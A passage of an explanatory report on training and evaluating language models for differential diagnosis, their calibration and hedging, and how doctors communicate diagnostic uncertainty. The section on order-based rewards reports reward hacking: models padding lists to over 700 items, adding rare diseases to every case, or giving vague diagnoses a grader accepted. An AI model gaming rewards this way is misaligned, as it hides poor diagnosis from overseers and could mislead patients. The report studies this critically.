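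reward = number of accepted diagnoses − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the diagnosis is on the accepted list and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. The researchers also trained a single-answer model with this penalty.

In one sample output, the model considers a feverish, underweight patient who is coughing up blood. Suppose that the first two of its three diagnoses are on the accepted list:

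| Diagnosis | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Pneumonia | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Bronchitis | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The reward is 2 − (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09)/3 = 1.69. If the list had also included bronchitis, the reward would have been 2.55. Finding another accepted diagnosis usually raises the reward more than adjusting the confidences does, because the penalty cannot exceed 1.

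The penalty still encourages honesty, because its expected value is always lowest when the model states the true chance that a diagnosis is on the list. If that chance is 40%, a stated confidence of 0.4 gives an average penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, compared with 0.49 for claiming 0.9 and 0.33 for claiming 0.1.

But this confidence is the chance that a condition is on the accepted list, which can include several conditions. A confidence of 0.4 in tuberculosis therefore means a 40% chance that tuberculosis is on the list, though a patient would almost certainly read it as a 40% chance of having the disease.

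### More alternatives, but a weaker first answer

Puri and colleagues tested each model on new DDXPlus cases. They either drew three separate answers from the single-answer models or changed the prompt to ask for three diagnoses in one reply.

| Training | How the model gave three answers | Coverage | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Three separate replies | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Single answer | One reply | 0.67 | 0.42 |
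| Set of three | One reply | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Single answer with confidence | Three separate replies | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Single answer with confidence | One reply | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Set of three with confidences | One reply | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Training for a set raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered top-1 accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42. In the version with confidences, coverage rose from 0.65 to 0.77 and top-1 accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43. Top-1 accuracy is more lenient here than in most studies, because the first answer only has to be somewhere on the accepted list.

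Coverage here also differs from the share of an expert's list that a model names, and the paper is inconsistent about what it measures. The formula defines it as the share of the model's three answers that are on the list. But if 79% of all answers and only 42% of first answers were on the list, the second and third answers would have to be right almost every time. The table makes more sense if 0.79 is the average number of accepted diagnoses the model gives per case. However, an appendix gives 0.78 for sets of two, 0.68 for sets of three and 0.62 for sets of five. Those figures look like shares, since the average number should rise as the model gives more answers. Training for a set clearly helped, but it is hard to tell by how much.

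The drop in top-1 accuracy may come more from asking for three answers than from the new training. Without confidences, the single-answer model's accuracy fell to 0.42 when the prompt asked for three diagnoses in one reply. Training the model to give a set of answers then raised coverage from 0.67 to 0.79 without lowering accuracy further. With confidences, the change of prompt lowered accuracy more, and the training recovered about half of the loss.

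The reward also doesn't train the model to put its best answer first. A list of tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis earns the same 1.69 in any order, as long as the confidence assigned to each diagnosis stays the same.

Top-1 accuracy did not fall in the paper's other two tests. On trivia questions with some of the necessary facts removed, it was 0.19 with either kind of training. On programming problems, training for several answers raised it from 0.29 to 0.49. In medicine, whether a less accurate first answer is worth accepting depends on the reader. A doctor deciding which tests to order may gain from two better alternatives, while a patient who reads only the first line is worse off.

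Generating the set in one reply also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). It took 677 on average, compared with 1,191 for three separate replies, which tended to repeat the same reasoning.

### What the confidences add

The penalty made the models' confidences much better calibrated. Puri and colleagues grouped first answers by stated confidence and measured the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The penalty reduced the average gap from 0.16 to 0.01 for models trained on sets, and from 0.34 to 0.02 for single-answer models.

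A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell easy cases from hard ones. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The set-trained model's confidence in its first answers had a Brier score of 0.24. Since 43% of those answers were right, a model that stated 43% for every patient would score 0.43 × 0.57, or about 0.25. The set-trained model's confidences were right on average but did little to separate reliable first answers from unreliable ones.

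Each trivia question had one right answer, and the models' three guesses included it less than 30% of the time. The three confidences should therefore usually have added up to much less than 1, but the multi-answer model tended to make them add up to 1 even after training. As a result, its first answers were worse calibrated than the single-answer model's, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.31 compared with 0.13.

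A chatbot with the same habit might give three conditions 40%, 30% and 30%, which leaves no chance that the patient has something else.

### Where the accepted diagnoses came from

A model trained in this way learns to reproduce the answer key, so the quality of the key matters. In *DDXPlus*, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) generated about 1.3 million patients, and no doctor wrote each patient's list of possible conditions.

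A program first drew an age, a sex and a travel history, then one of 49 diseases that can cause cough, sore throat or breathing problems. It drew symptoms and risk factors according to how often they accompany that disease, mostly as if they were independent of one another. The probabilities came from a database that a telemedicine company had compiled from over 20,000 medical papers. The researchers gave all the findings to the company's rule-based diagnostic system, which returned a ranked list of conditions with a score for each. They discarded simulated patients whose true disease was missing from the list, and removed any condition outside the 49 from the lists.

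These choices make the cases tidier than real ones. The true disease is always on the list, whereas real doctors sometimes fail to think of it. Rare diseases also appear far too often, because the researchers raised every disease's rate to at least 10% to get enough cases of each.

The listed diagnoses are alternative explanations, as Kesmen and colleagues point out, and the simulated patient has only one of them, although Puri and colleagues describe them as simultaneously correct. The true disease is at the top of the list in just over 70% of cases. In one of the other cases, a 79-year-old woman has a collapsed lung, but the system ranks it last of seven, at 6%, behind several heart conditions and acid reflux. A model that answered with the top three, all heart conditions, would earn full marks without mentioning the collapsed lung.

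In another case, the reward favoured acid reflux over a more dangerous condition. A 61-year-old man with fever is short of breath, has stabbing chest pain and is coughing up blood. Both set-trained models put pulmonary embolism first, followed by pneumonia and tuberculosis. Pulmonary embolism is a standard must-not-miss condition, but it received no reward because it was not among the nine accepted diagnoses, which included acid reflux. With the model's confidences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, its answer received a reward of 1.58. Replacing pulmonary embolism with acid reflux would have raised the reward to 2.55, so training on this case teaches the model to leave out pulmonary embolism.

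DDXPlus labels each disease with a severity level, which could make up for some of this. Fansi Tchango and colleagues did not use the labels in their experiments, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* rewards every accepted diagnosis equally. Higher rewards for severe conditions would still not help the man with a possible clot, because the clot is not in the answer key.

The scoring has other limits. The model must name three conditions even when one or five would be better. Its wording must also match the answer key exactly, so "heart attack" earns nothing if the key has "Possible NSTEMI / STEMI", the technical terms for two kinds of heart attack. Some of the improvement over the untrained model's coverage of 0.31 may therefore come from learning the 49 approved names. The paper also tests only one small model, so it is unclear whether a much larger one would gain as much.

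Even so, there is separate evidence that the training target matters. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained an older kind of diagnostic system, which was not a language model. It recovered 22% of the conditions on the reference lists when they trained it to predict the one true disease, and 85% when they trained it on the lists themselves. The first version ranked the true disease first 97% of the time, so it had learned the task it was trained on.

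### Rewarding the order as well

Taveekitworachai and colleagues tried a reward of 1 when the right answer came first in the model's list, 1/2 when it came second, 1/3 when it came third, and so on. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, and used medical exam questions rewritten without the answer options. The right answer appeared somewhere in the trained model's list 61.6% of the time, up from 40.0%. But when they asked the same model for a single short answer, its accuracy fell from 43.2% to 21.9%.

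This reward has a loophole, because adding a condition to the end of the list can never lower the score and might raise it. Under this reward or a similar one that ignored order, four other models produced lists averaging over 700 items, though the researchers suspect that some of the length came from models repeating themselves because they had failed to learn when to stop.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, closed the loophole by dividing a fixed total reward of 1 among the positions in the list. Under the setting they used for a patient's first assessment, the right diagnosis in a list of three earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. It earns the full 1 if it is the only diagnosis listed.

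This brings back the original problem. For the headache patient, naming all three conditions would earn 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.35 × 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.38 on average, while naming only haemorrhage would earn 0.40. For any patient with one true disease, a longer list can never earn more on average than the most likely condition alone, because a weighted average of the probabilities can never exceed the largest of them. Hua and colleagues also add a bonus of 0.1 if the model requests tests that can distinguish between the conditions it has listed. If a list of one cannot earn the bonus, the bonus would make the longer list the better choice here.

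Their models also learned other ways to score higher without diagnosing better. Some added rare diseases to every case, since those were occasionally right. Others gave diagnoses so vague that the language model grading them accepted them for many different diseases. The researchers added a penalty and checked answers against related but wrong diagnoses from the original case report. An answer that also matched most of those was too vague to count.

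### Holding one hypothesis while ordering tests

Other researchers train models to decide what to find out next. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) built one such system, LA-CDM, in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. It uses one small language model in two roles. In the first, the model names the most likely diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. In the second, it reads that hypothesis and either orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. Each new result goes back to the first role, and the cycle repeats.

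The model's reward for its stated confidence is log(c) if its hypothesis is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong, where c is the confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. As with the Brier score, the model maximises its expected reward by reporting its true confidence, but this reward penalises confident mistakes more severely. A separate reward gives credit for a correct final diagnosis and subtracts the cost of the tests.

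The researchers used the records of 2,400 real patients who had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis, and set some of the records aside for testing.

| System | Average accuracy across the four diseases | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| LA-CDM after training | 81.3% | $1,296 |
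| The same base model, trained and given every result | 92.8% | $3,793 |

The stated hypothesis seems to help. In a version of the experiment that ignored costs, removing the first role lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 78.5%.

LA-CDM works more like a doctor with a working diagnosis than the set-trained models do, because it revises its hypothesis as test results arrive. But it does not keep a differential. A confidence of 6 out of 10 in appendicitis expresses uncertainty without identifying the other possible conditions. The model also had only four diseases to choose from, and every patient had one of them. The records contain only the tests that the patients' doctors had ordered, so the model could learn to skip unnecessary tests but could not try others.

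Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained a similar system that simulates the test results, which removes this last restriction. They rewarded a correct final diagnosis, relevant tests and few turns. The reward has no term for keeping alternatives open, and rewarding speed could encourage premature closure if the other terms did not outweigh it.

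### Getting a better list without training

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models*, improved lists of possible diagnoses through prompting alone. Their method, Dual-Inf, first prompts a model to list conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. It then prompts the model to list the symptoms each condition usually causes, without reference to the patient. A third step compares the two sets of answers, removes poorly supported diagnoses and returns them to the model for another attempt.

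On 570 written cases, GPT-4 with Dual-Inf had an accuracy of 0.533 on the differential, compared with 0.472 for the best competing prompt. Much of the gain came from having the model try again, since accuracy was 0.453 without that step. Clinicians also examined the explanations in 100 cases that the competing prompt had explained wrongly. Dual-Inf still left out important evidence in about 76 of them, compared with about 89 for the other prompt.

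Puri and colleagues conclude that prompting is a poor substitute for training on sets, but they tested only one small model. Larger general models seem better at producing lists on request. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a ranked list instead of a short answer, the share of exam questions for which it gave the right answer rose from 49.2% to 68.5%. The lists averaged only 3.4 items. Some of that gain comes from having more guesses, but the model could evidently produce many right answers that it did not give when limited to one.

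### Whether leading developers train this way

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* and *Single Answer Is Not Enough* describe single-answer rewards as typical, but neither documents how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their current chatbots. Chatbots are also trained in other ways, such as learning which of two replies people prefer, and people may well prefer a reply that mentions several possibilities. Single-answer rewards are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for why commercial chatbots settle on one diagnosis.

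Researchers are also working on the problem outside medicine. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, trains models to match a spread of good solutions instead of only the best one, and reports more varied and better answers on optimisation problems. A developer using such a method for diagnosis would still need an answer key that includes the dangerous conditions, and DDXPlus does not reliably provide one.

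## How models state likelihood in words and numbers

A list of possible conditions is more useful if the reader can tell how likely each one is. Chatbots usually convey this with words such as "probably" and sometimes with percentages. Researchers can also measure the probabilities a model assigns to its own text and how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

### Four ways to get a likelihood from a model

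Take the invented patient whose headache peaked within a minute, and whose most likely diagnosis is brain haemorrhage, at 40%. Even if a model had worked out this figure perfectly, the four methods could give very different results:

| Method | Possible result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Possibly a brain haemorrhage" | Which phrase the model chooses |
| Stated percentage | "40%" | Which number the model writes when someone asks for one |
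| Probability of the text | 97% | How likely the model is to continue "The most likely diagnosis is" with "brain haemorrhage" |
| Repeated answers | 97 out of 100 | How often the model names haemorrhage when someone asks again |

The last two results are close to 100% because haemorrhage is the right answer to "Which diagnosis is most likely?" A model can assign a condition a probability close to 100% as the answer to that question even when the patient probably does not have the condition.

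The probabilities a model assigns to text also depend on wording. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) distinguishes between how likely particular words are to follow a prompt and how probable each state of the world is, given the evidence. If a model gives 50% to "brain haemorrhage" and 47% to "bleed on the brain", a researcher has to add the two because they name the same condition. The researcher still has to check the total against real outcomes before treating it as the chance of disease.

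Asking a model the same question repeatedly samples from much the same probabilities, so it has much the same weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time if its answers share a bias from the prompt or lack the same piece of evidence. For example, if the user forgot to mention a new medicine, none of the answers will account for it.

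A model generates a percentage such as "40%" in the same way as the rest of its text. Although a percentage looks most like what a patient wants to know, nothing guarantees that 40% of similar patients have the disease. The only way to show that the percentages are accurate is to compare them with the diagnoses of many patients.

### Do stated percentages match the model's decisions?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. They used four diagnostic tasks covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it saw the same facts and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

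Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If the percentage reflected everything relevant the model had found in the records, about 30% of the diagnosed patients and about 30% of the others would have the disease. If 20 of the 40 diagnosed patients have it but only 10 of the other 60 do, the diagnoses contain information that the percentage left out.

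Yamin and colleagues found that, in all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decision contained some information about disease that its stated percentage did not, though usually little for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated percentage made predictions of disease 15% more accurate on average for Llama 4 Scout, measured by squared error, but only 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. Models were also generally more willing to diagnose when they stated higher percentages. The one clear exception was Llama 4 Scout on fever.

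The percentages were less consistent with one another. In the headache example, 10% of patients have a sudden onset, and 40% of those have a haemorrhage, compared with 1.1% of the rest. The probability of haemorrhage before onset is known must therefore be 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 1.1%, or about 5%. If a model gave the same figures for the two groups but 15% overall, its percentages would be inconsistent. The discrepancies in the models' percentages were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies.

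The decision tests don't measure whether the percentages are right. A model that puts the chance of heart disease at 80% and makes decisions consistent with that estimate can pass them even if the true chance is 20%. Each task also involved only one condition, which was either present or absent, so the results don't show how well models divide probability among five possible conditions.

### Whether models know what they do not know

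*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble recognising the limits of their knowledge, adjusting their confidence and noticing when a question lacked the information needed to answer it. The paper's test, MetaMedQA, includes medical exam questions with no right option and others that nobody could answer.

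*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) gave the test's 1,373 questions to a small older model and a much stronger newer one:

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 58% | 82% |
| Recognised that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
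| Recognised that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1 nano overstated its accuracy by 23 points and GPT-5.5 by 6. The third row shows whether confidence helps identify mistakes, where 50% is no better than chance. GPT-4.1 nano's Brier score was 0.318, worse than the 0.246 it would have received by always stating 56.4% confidence. GPT-5.5's score was 0.112, a little better than the 0.128 it would have received by always stating 84.9%.

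The title of Griot and colleagues' paper therefore overstates the problem in newer models, but they still have it. GPT-5.5 failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was still high when it was wrong.

A model can be highly confident in its wrong answers and still be well calibrated on average. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), three older models answered simulated patients' questions about scan reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Grok 4 gave a rating of at least 8 to every answer that contained clinically significant misinformation. But it was 94.9% accurate overall, so rating every answer 9 or 10 would have been about right on average, though it would not have helped anyone find the dangerous mistakes.

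### How far a new finding should shift a diagnosis

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a test that medical schools use to compare a person's judgements in ambiguous situations with those of a panel of experts. The person reads a case, a hypothesis and a new finding, then rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, usually from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

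An answer usually earns credit in proportion to how many panel members chose it. If five of ten doctors choose +2, four choose +1 and one chooses 0, then +2 earns 1 point, +1 earns 0.8 and 0 earns 0.2. Someone who reacts strongly to every finding will lose points on questions where most of the panel saw little reason to change their minds.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* assembled 750 such questions and compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the version McCoy and colleagues published in 2025, which tested ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Models matched or beat students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The models chose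 extreme shifts too often and failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format to 194 real emergency cases, revealing evidence in stages and asking for a ranked list at each stage. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2. Agreement between the models' shifts and the doctors' ranged from 0.54 to 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 both with and without extra reasoning.

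The models differed greatly in how readily they changed their estimates. Claude 4.5 Thinking reported a shift 737 times and GPT-5.2 Thinking 323 times, so not all models tend to overreact.

GPT-5.2's agreement rose to 0.80 when it was also given a doctor's explanation of each finding. Mehandru and colleagues think this may show that models have difficulty updating their beliefs even when they have the medical knowledge. But in one explanation the paper quotes, the doctor calls pulmonary embolism "the least likely diagnosis", which reveals much of the answer.

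Script concordance tests measure agreement with doctors, who may be wrong. Two emergency physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. If most of a panel stuck with migraine after learning that a headache came on suddenly, a model that followed Bayes' theorem would lose points for changing its estimate more than they did.

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's o1-preview to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test result in five primary care cases. They compared its estimates with reference figures from research and with the estimates of GPT-4 and 553 practitioners. The model performed about as well as GPT-4, except on a stress test for heart disease, where its estimates were closer to the reference range than those of GPT-4 or the practitioners. Five cases and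 a 2024 model are limited evidence, and this experiment supports the title's claim of "superhuman" performance much less than the paper's diagnostic tests do.

Outside medicine, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. However, it measured consistency as the correlation between expected and observed updates, so a model whose updates were always half the expected size could still get a perfect score.

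### Putting a known likelihood into words

A model that has the right probability can still choose the wrong word for it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this step separately by giving nine models outputs from an imaginary prediction program. Each output contained 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, clustered around a known value. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

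Likelihood and uncertainty are different. A doctor might put the chance of haemorrhage at 40% based on a large study or as a rough guess. The stated likelihood is the same either way, but if it is a guess, the true figure could easily be 20% or 60%.

The researchers used 100 combinations of likelihood and uncertainty in six settings, including cancer prediction and restaurant recommendations, and repeated each trial ten times at each of ten levels of randomness. They scored consistency by how often a model chose the same phrase for the same input. Their "calibration" score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, and it is lower when a model leaves phrases unused. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

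GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent and scored 0.96 on calibration for likelihood. Its phrases differed from the meanings experts assign to them by an average of only 8 percentage points. The next best models were Qwen3-32B at 0.78 and Qwen3-4B at 0.70, and most of the others did much worse. Most of the nine models were small, so the paper's general conclusion that models are miscalibrated may not apply to how today's leading chatbots describe likelihood.

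No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Giving models the exact likelihood and a measure of certainty did not help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in putting numbers into words.

The uncertainty scores probably understate how well the models did. All the sets of probabilities were fairly tightly clustered: around a likelihood of 45%, the standard deviation was about 7 percentage points in the least certain case and under 2 in the most certain. "Completely uncertain" would have described none of them well, yet models lost points for never using it. When the researchers scored the same answers against the actual spread of the probabilities, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

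Phrases also have no fixed numerical meaning. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used four models to rank 42 hedging phrases from chest X-ray reports by certainty. Six doctors then judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average. The certainty a phrase expresses can depend on context, so "probably pneumonia" can express a different degree of certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history". The most common hedge in the reports was "or", which radiologists use to name more than one possible finding.

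### How doubt disappears in a rewrite

Patients may also ask a chatbot to explain a report in which a doctor has expressed doubt. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether models preserve that doubt. They collected 1,200 clinical documents and used a program to find 9,184 statements at five levels of certainty: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and something to check for. Three models summarised the documents for clinicians and rewrote them for patients.

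| Model and task | Statements retained | Of those, same level kept | Of those, made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinician summary | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, clinician summary | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinician summary | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 47% | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, patient version | 48% | 38% | 43% |

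When models kept a statement, they preserved its level of doubt less than half the time. They made about two in five of the kept statements definite, for example by changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", and seldom added doubt. Only 11% to 18% of the original statements reached the patient version with the same level of doubt (the first two columns multiplied together). Some omissions are reasonable, since a patient doesn't need to read about every symptom they don't have.

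Telling models to preserve uncertain statements helped, especially in summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, with the share of retained statements at the right level of certainty rising from 46% to 63%. In versions written for patients, no model reached 50%.

These figures are an uncertain measure of how often the models left out doubt. About a third of the statements were firm denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which expressed no doubt to leave out. The matching was automatic and may have missed hedges or denials that the models had reworded in everyday language. Two reviewers checked a sample of the extracted statements and judged 82% of them correct.

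### What this means for a list of five conditions

Du and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash sets of two to five statements and asked it to rank them from most to least certain.

| Statements to rank | Whole order right | Expected from guessing | Pairs to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 3 |
| 4 | 68% | 4% | 6 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.8% | 10 |

A single reversed pair makes the whole order wrong, so the fall from 86% to 48% does not mean that the model became worse at comparing statements. The paper also reports Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau stayed above 0.72 for every length, so at least 86% of pairs were in the right order. With five statements, that is at most 1.4 reversed pairs out of ten on average.

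If a chatbot ordered a five-item differential equally well, about half of its lists would contain a mistake. Most mistakes would probably involve neighbouring conditions, because the model had most trouble with fine distinctions, such as between "probable" and "possible". The order of the first and fifth conditions would therefore be much more reliable than the order of the third and fourth.

Ordering a real differential is harder in that a chatbot has to estimate the likelihoods itself first, whereas Gemini ranked phrases a doctor had already used to express a judgement.

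### Hedges that name what is unknown

A chatbot can express doubt without giving the reader any useful information. If it ends every reply with "please see a doctor", the reader cannot use that sentence to judge whether a headache is a migraine or a haemorrhage.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, first posted September 2026) distinguishes such generic hedges from specific ones. Its rubric has five levels for expressed uncertainty. The examples below are invented replies to someone who reports a bad headache but doesn't say how it began.

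| Level | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expresses false certainty | "This is a migraine." |
| 2 | Hedges generically | "It may be a migraine, but please see a doctor." |
| 3 | Names the source of the uncertainty | "Without knowing how fast the pain came on, I can't rule out a brain haemorrhage." |
| 4 | Matches its confidence to the evidence and separates what is known from what is missing | "Migraine is more likely, since you've had similar headaches before. A haemorrhage is less likely, but you haven't said how fast the pain came on." |
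| 5 | Also explains what would reduce the uncertainty | The level 4 reply, plus: "If it peaked within a minute, get emergency care now. If it built up over hours, a haemorrhage is much less likely." |

The level 2 reply includes a hedge and a referral, but it doesn't tell the reader that the speed of onset matters. The level 3 reply does, so someone whose pain peaked within a minute may realise that they have left out something important. The level 5 reply also explains what to do with that information.

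These levels apply to one reply at a time, so they don't measure calibration. A chatbot could reach level 5 in every reply and still overestimate the chance of haemorrhage each time. The rubric scores two related skills separately: revising a differential by the right amount when new evidence arrives, and asking for missing information. A model that never asks for an essential fact can score at most 2 out of 5 on the second skill.

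Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores, or whether higher scores are associated with better care. Raters also need a list of the missing facts that matter in each case, written in advance, because a chatbot can hedge specifically but name the wrong fact. "Without an eye test, I can't be sure" sounds as careful as the reply about onset, but an ordinary eye test would do little to rule out a haemorrhage.

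## How doctors tell patients that several causes are possible

A doctor who suspects several conditions has to decide which to mention and how to describe them. Regulators have told doctors to be open about their doubts, and researchers have studied what doctors say and how patients react.

### What professional guidance asks for

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, states in *Decision making and consent* that doctors who are uncertain about a diagnosis should explain this to the patient. If they can't answer a question, they should also explain whether they are unsure themselves or the matter is inherently uncertain. A colleague may recognise a rash that puzzles one doctor, but nobody can establish for certain whether a headache that went away last week was a migraine.

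The GMC brought this guidance into force in November 2020. Under it, doctors may withhold information that a patient needs for a decision only if sharing it would cause serious harm, and upsetting the patient does not count as serious harm. Doctors should not rely on assumptions about what a patient wants to know. The guidance does not specify how unlikely a condition must be before a doctor can leave it out, or which words to use.

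Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) note in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* that a 2015 court ruling requires UK doctors to disclose the material risks of treatments, but that this duty may not extend to the differential diagnosis. In the US, a 2012 Wisconsin case established that a physician could have a duty to disclose diagnostic uncertainty.

### What doctors say

In early 2022, Cox and colleagues gave four written cases to 36 doctors, from recent graduates to consultants, at five UK hospitals. After reading each case, the doctors told an interviewer exactly what they would tell a typical patient. The researchers did not mention diagnostic uncertainty in the recruitment material, to avoid prompting the doctors.

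Every case left some doubt. In one, a 30-year-old man had a severe headache that came on over about ten minutes. A brain scan within three hours was normal, and the doctor was about to send him home. A normal scan that early makes bleeding around the brain very unlikely but cannot rule it out.

| Case | What the doctor told the patient | Share of doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing bowel trouble, probably irritable bowel syndrome | Mentioned other conditions | 53% |
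| Anaemia, cause unknown | Named a harmless cause | 83% |
| Anaemia, cause unknown | Mentioned cancer | 42% |
| Chest pain, normal tests | Admitted having no explanation for the pain | 36% |
| Severe headache, normal scan | Discussed how reliably the scan detects a bleed | 39% |
| Severe headache, normal scan | Admitted having no clear cause for the headache | 25% |

In the anaemia case, which involved ordering a test for myeloma, a blood cancer, more than half of the doctors would have tested the patient without mentioning cancer. In the bowel case, half presented irritable bowel syndrome as a definite diagnosis, and only one said outright that the diagnosis might be wrong. When doctors had no explanation for chest pain or a headache, about a third guessed at a harmless cause, such as a pulled muscle or a migraine.

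A doctor can therefore keep several conditions in mind and still tell the patient about only one. In the bowel case, nearly half of these doctors would have given the patient a single answer, although Rao and colleagues contrasted clinicians who preserve uncertainty with models that settle on one answer.

The interviewer did not reply to the doctors, and a real patient's questions might have drawn out more. But the doctors may also have presented an idealised version of how they talk. Research on real consultations also finds little discussion of doubt. Cox, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, reviewed 16 studies. In one, Robins and colleagues analysed 263 recorded visits to American doctors, who spent less than 1% of the average visit explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis. In another, some New Zealand general practitioners (GPs) gave back pain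 a specific label even though they could not establish the cause, partly to reassure themselves.

### Shared aims, opposite methods

The 36 hospital doctors had similar aims but disagreed about how to achieve them. Most thought naming an unlikely but dangerous disease would frighten patients, and some preferred a vague phrase such as "something sinister". A few thought not mentioning the disease would frighten them more. One imagined a patient going home, being asked by relatives whether it could be cancer, and having to say the doctor never mentioned it.

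The doctors also disagreed about how discussing uncertainty affects trust. One saw no point in telling patients that a scan might have missed something, because patients take their confidence from the doctor's. Another thought that a patient who later turned out to have cancer would lose less confidence in a doctor who had openly considered it and explained why it seemed unlikely. Doctors also differed on whether to tell an anxious patient more than usual or less.

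Doctors also had practical reasons for what they told patients. Several worried about overloading patients, since anaemia at 75 has very many possible causes. One feared that talk of false negatives would lead patients to demand more tests, while another used the limits of testing to explain why more tests would not help. One named cancer so that a patient whose results got lost would phone and ask for them.

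Most of the doctors had received no formal teaching on the subject. Their disagreements are largely about how patients react, which experiments can test.

### "Not sure", a list or the likeliest cause

The closest human parallel to a chatbot's choice comes from Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*. The researchers recruited 71 parents, mostly mothers, in a large US city. Each parent read about a doctor who could not yet explain a child's three weeks of stomach pain. The researchers randomly assigned parents to one of three versions, whose wording The Medical Republic's *The right way to say you’re not sure* paraphrases:

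- The doctor is not sure which disease it is.
- The doctor gives a broad differential, saying that it could be this disease or that one.
- The doctor names the disease that is most likely.

Parents then filled in a questionnaire. Those whose doctor was "not sure" thought the doctor less competent, had less trust and confidence in the doctor, and were less inclined to follow instructions. Parents responded similarly to the broad differential and the "most likely" diagnosis.

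This suggests that parents do not object to doubt itself. Both of the better-received doctors implied that they might be wrong, but they also named at least one disease.

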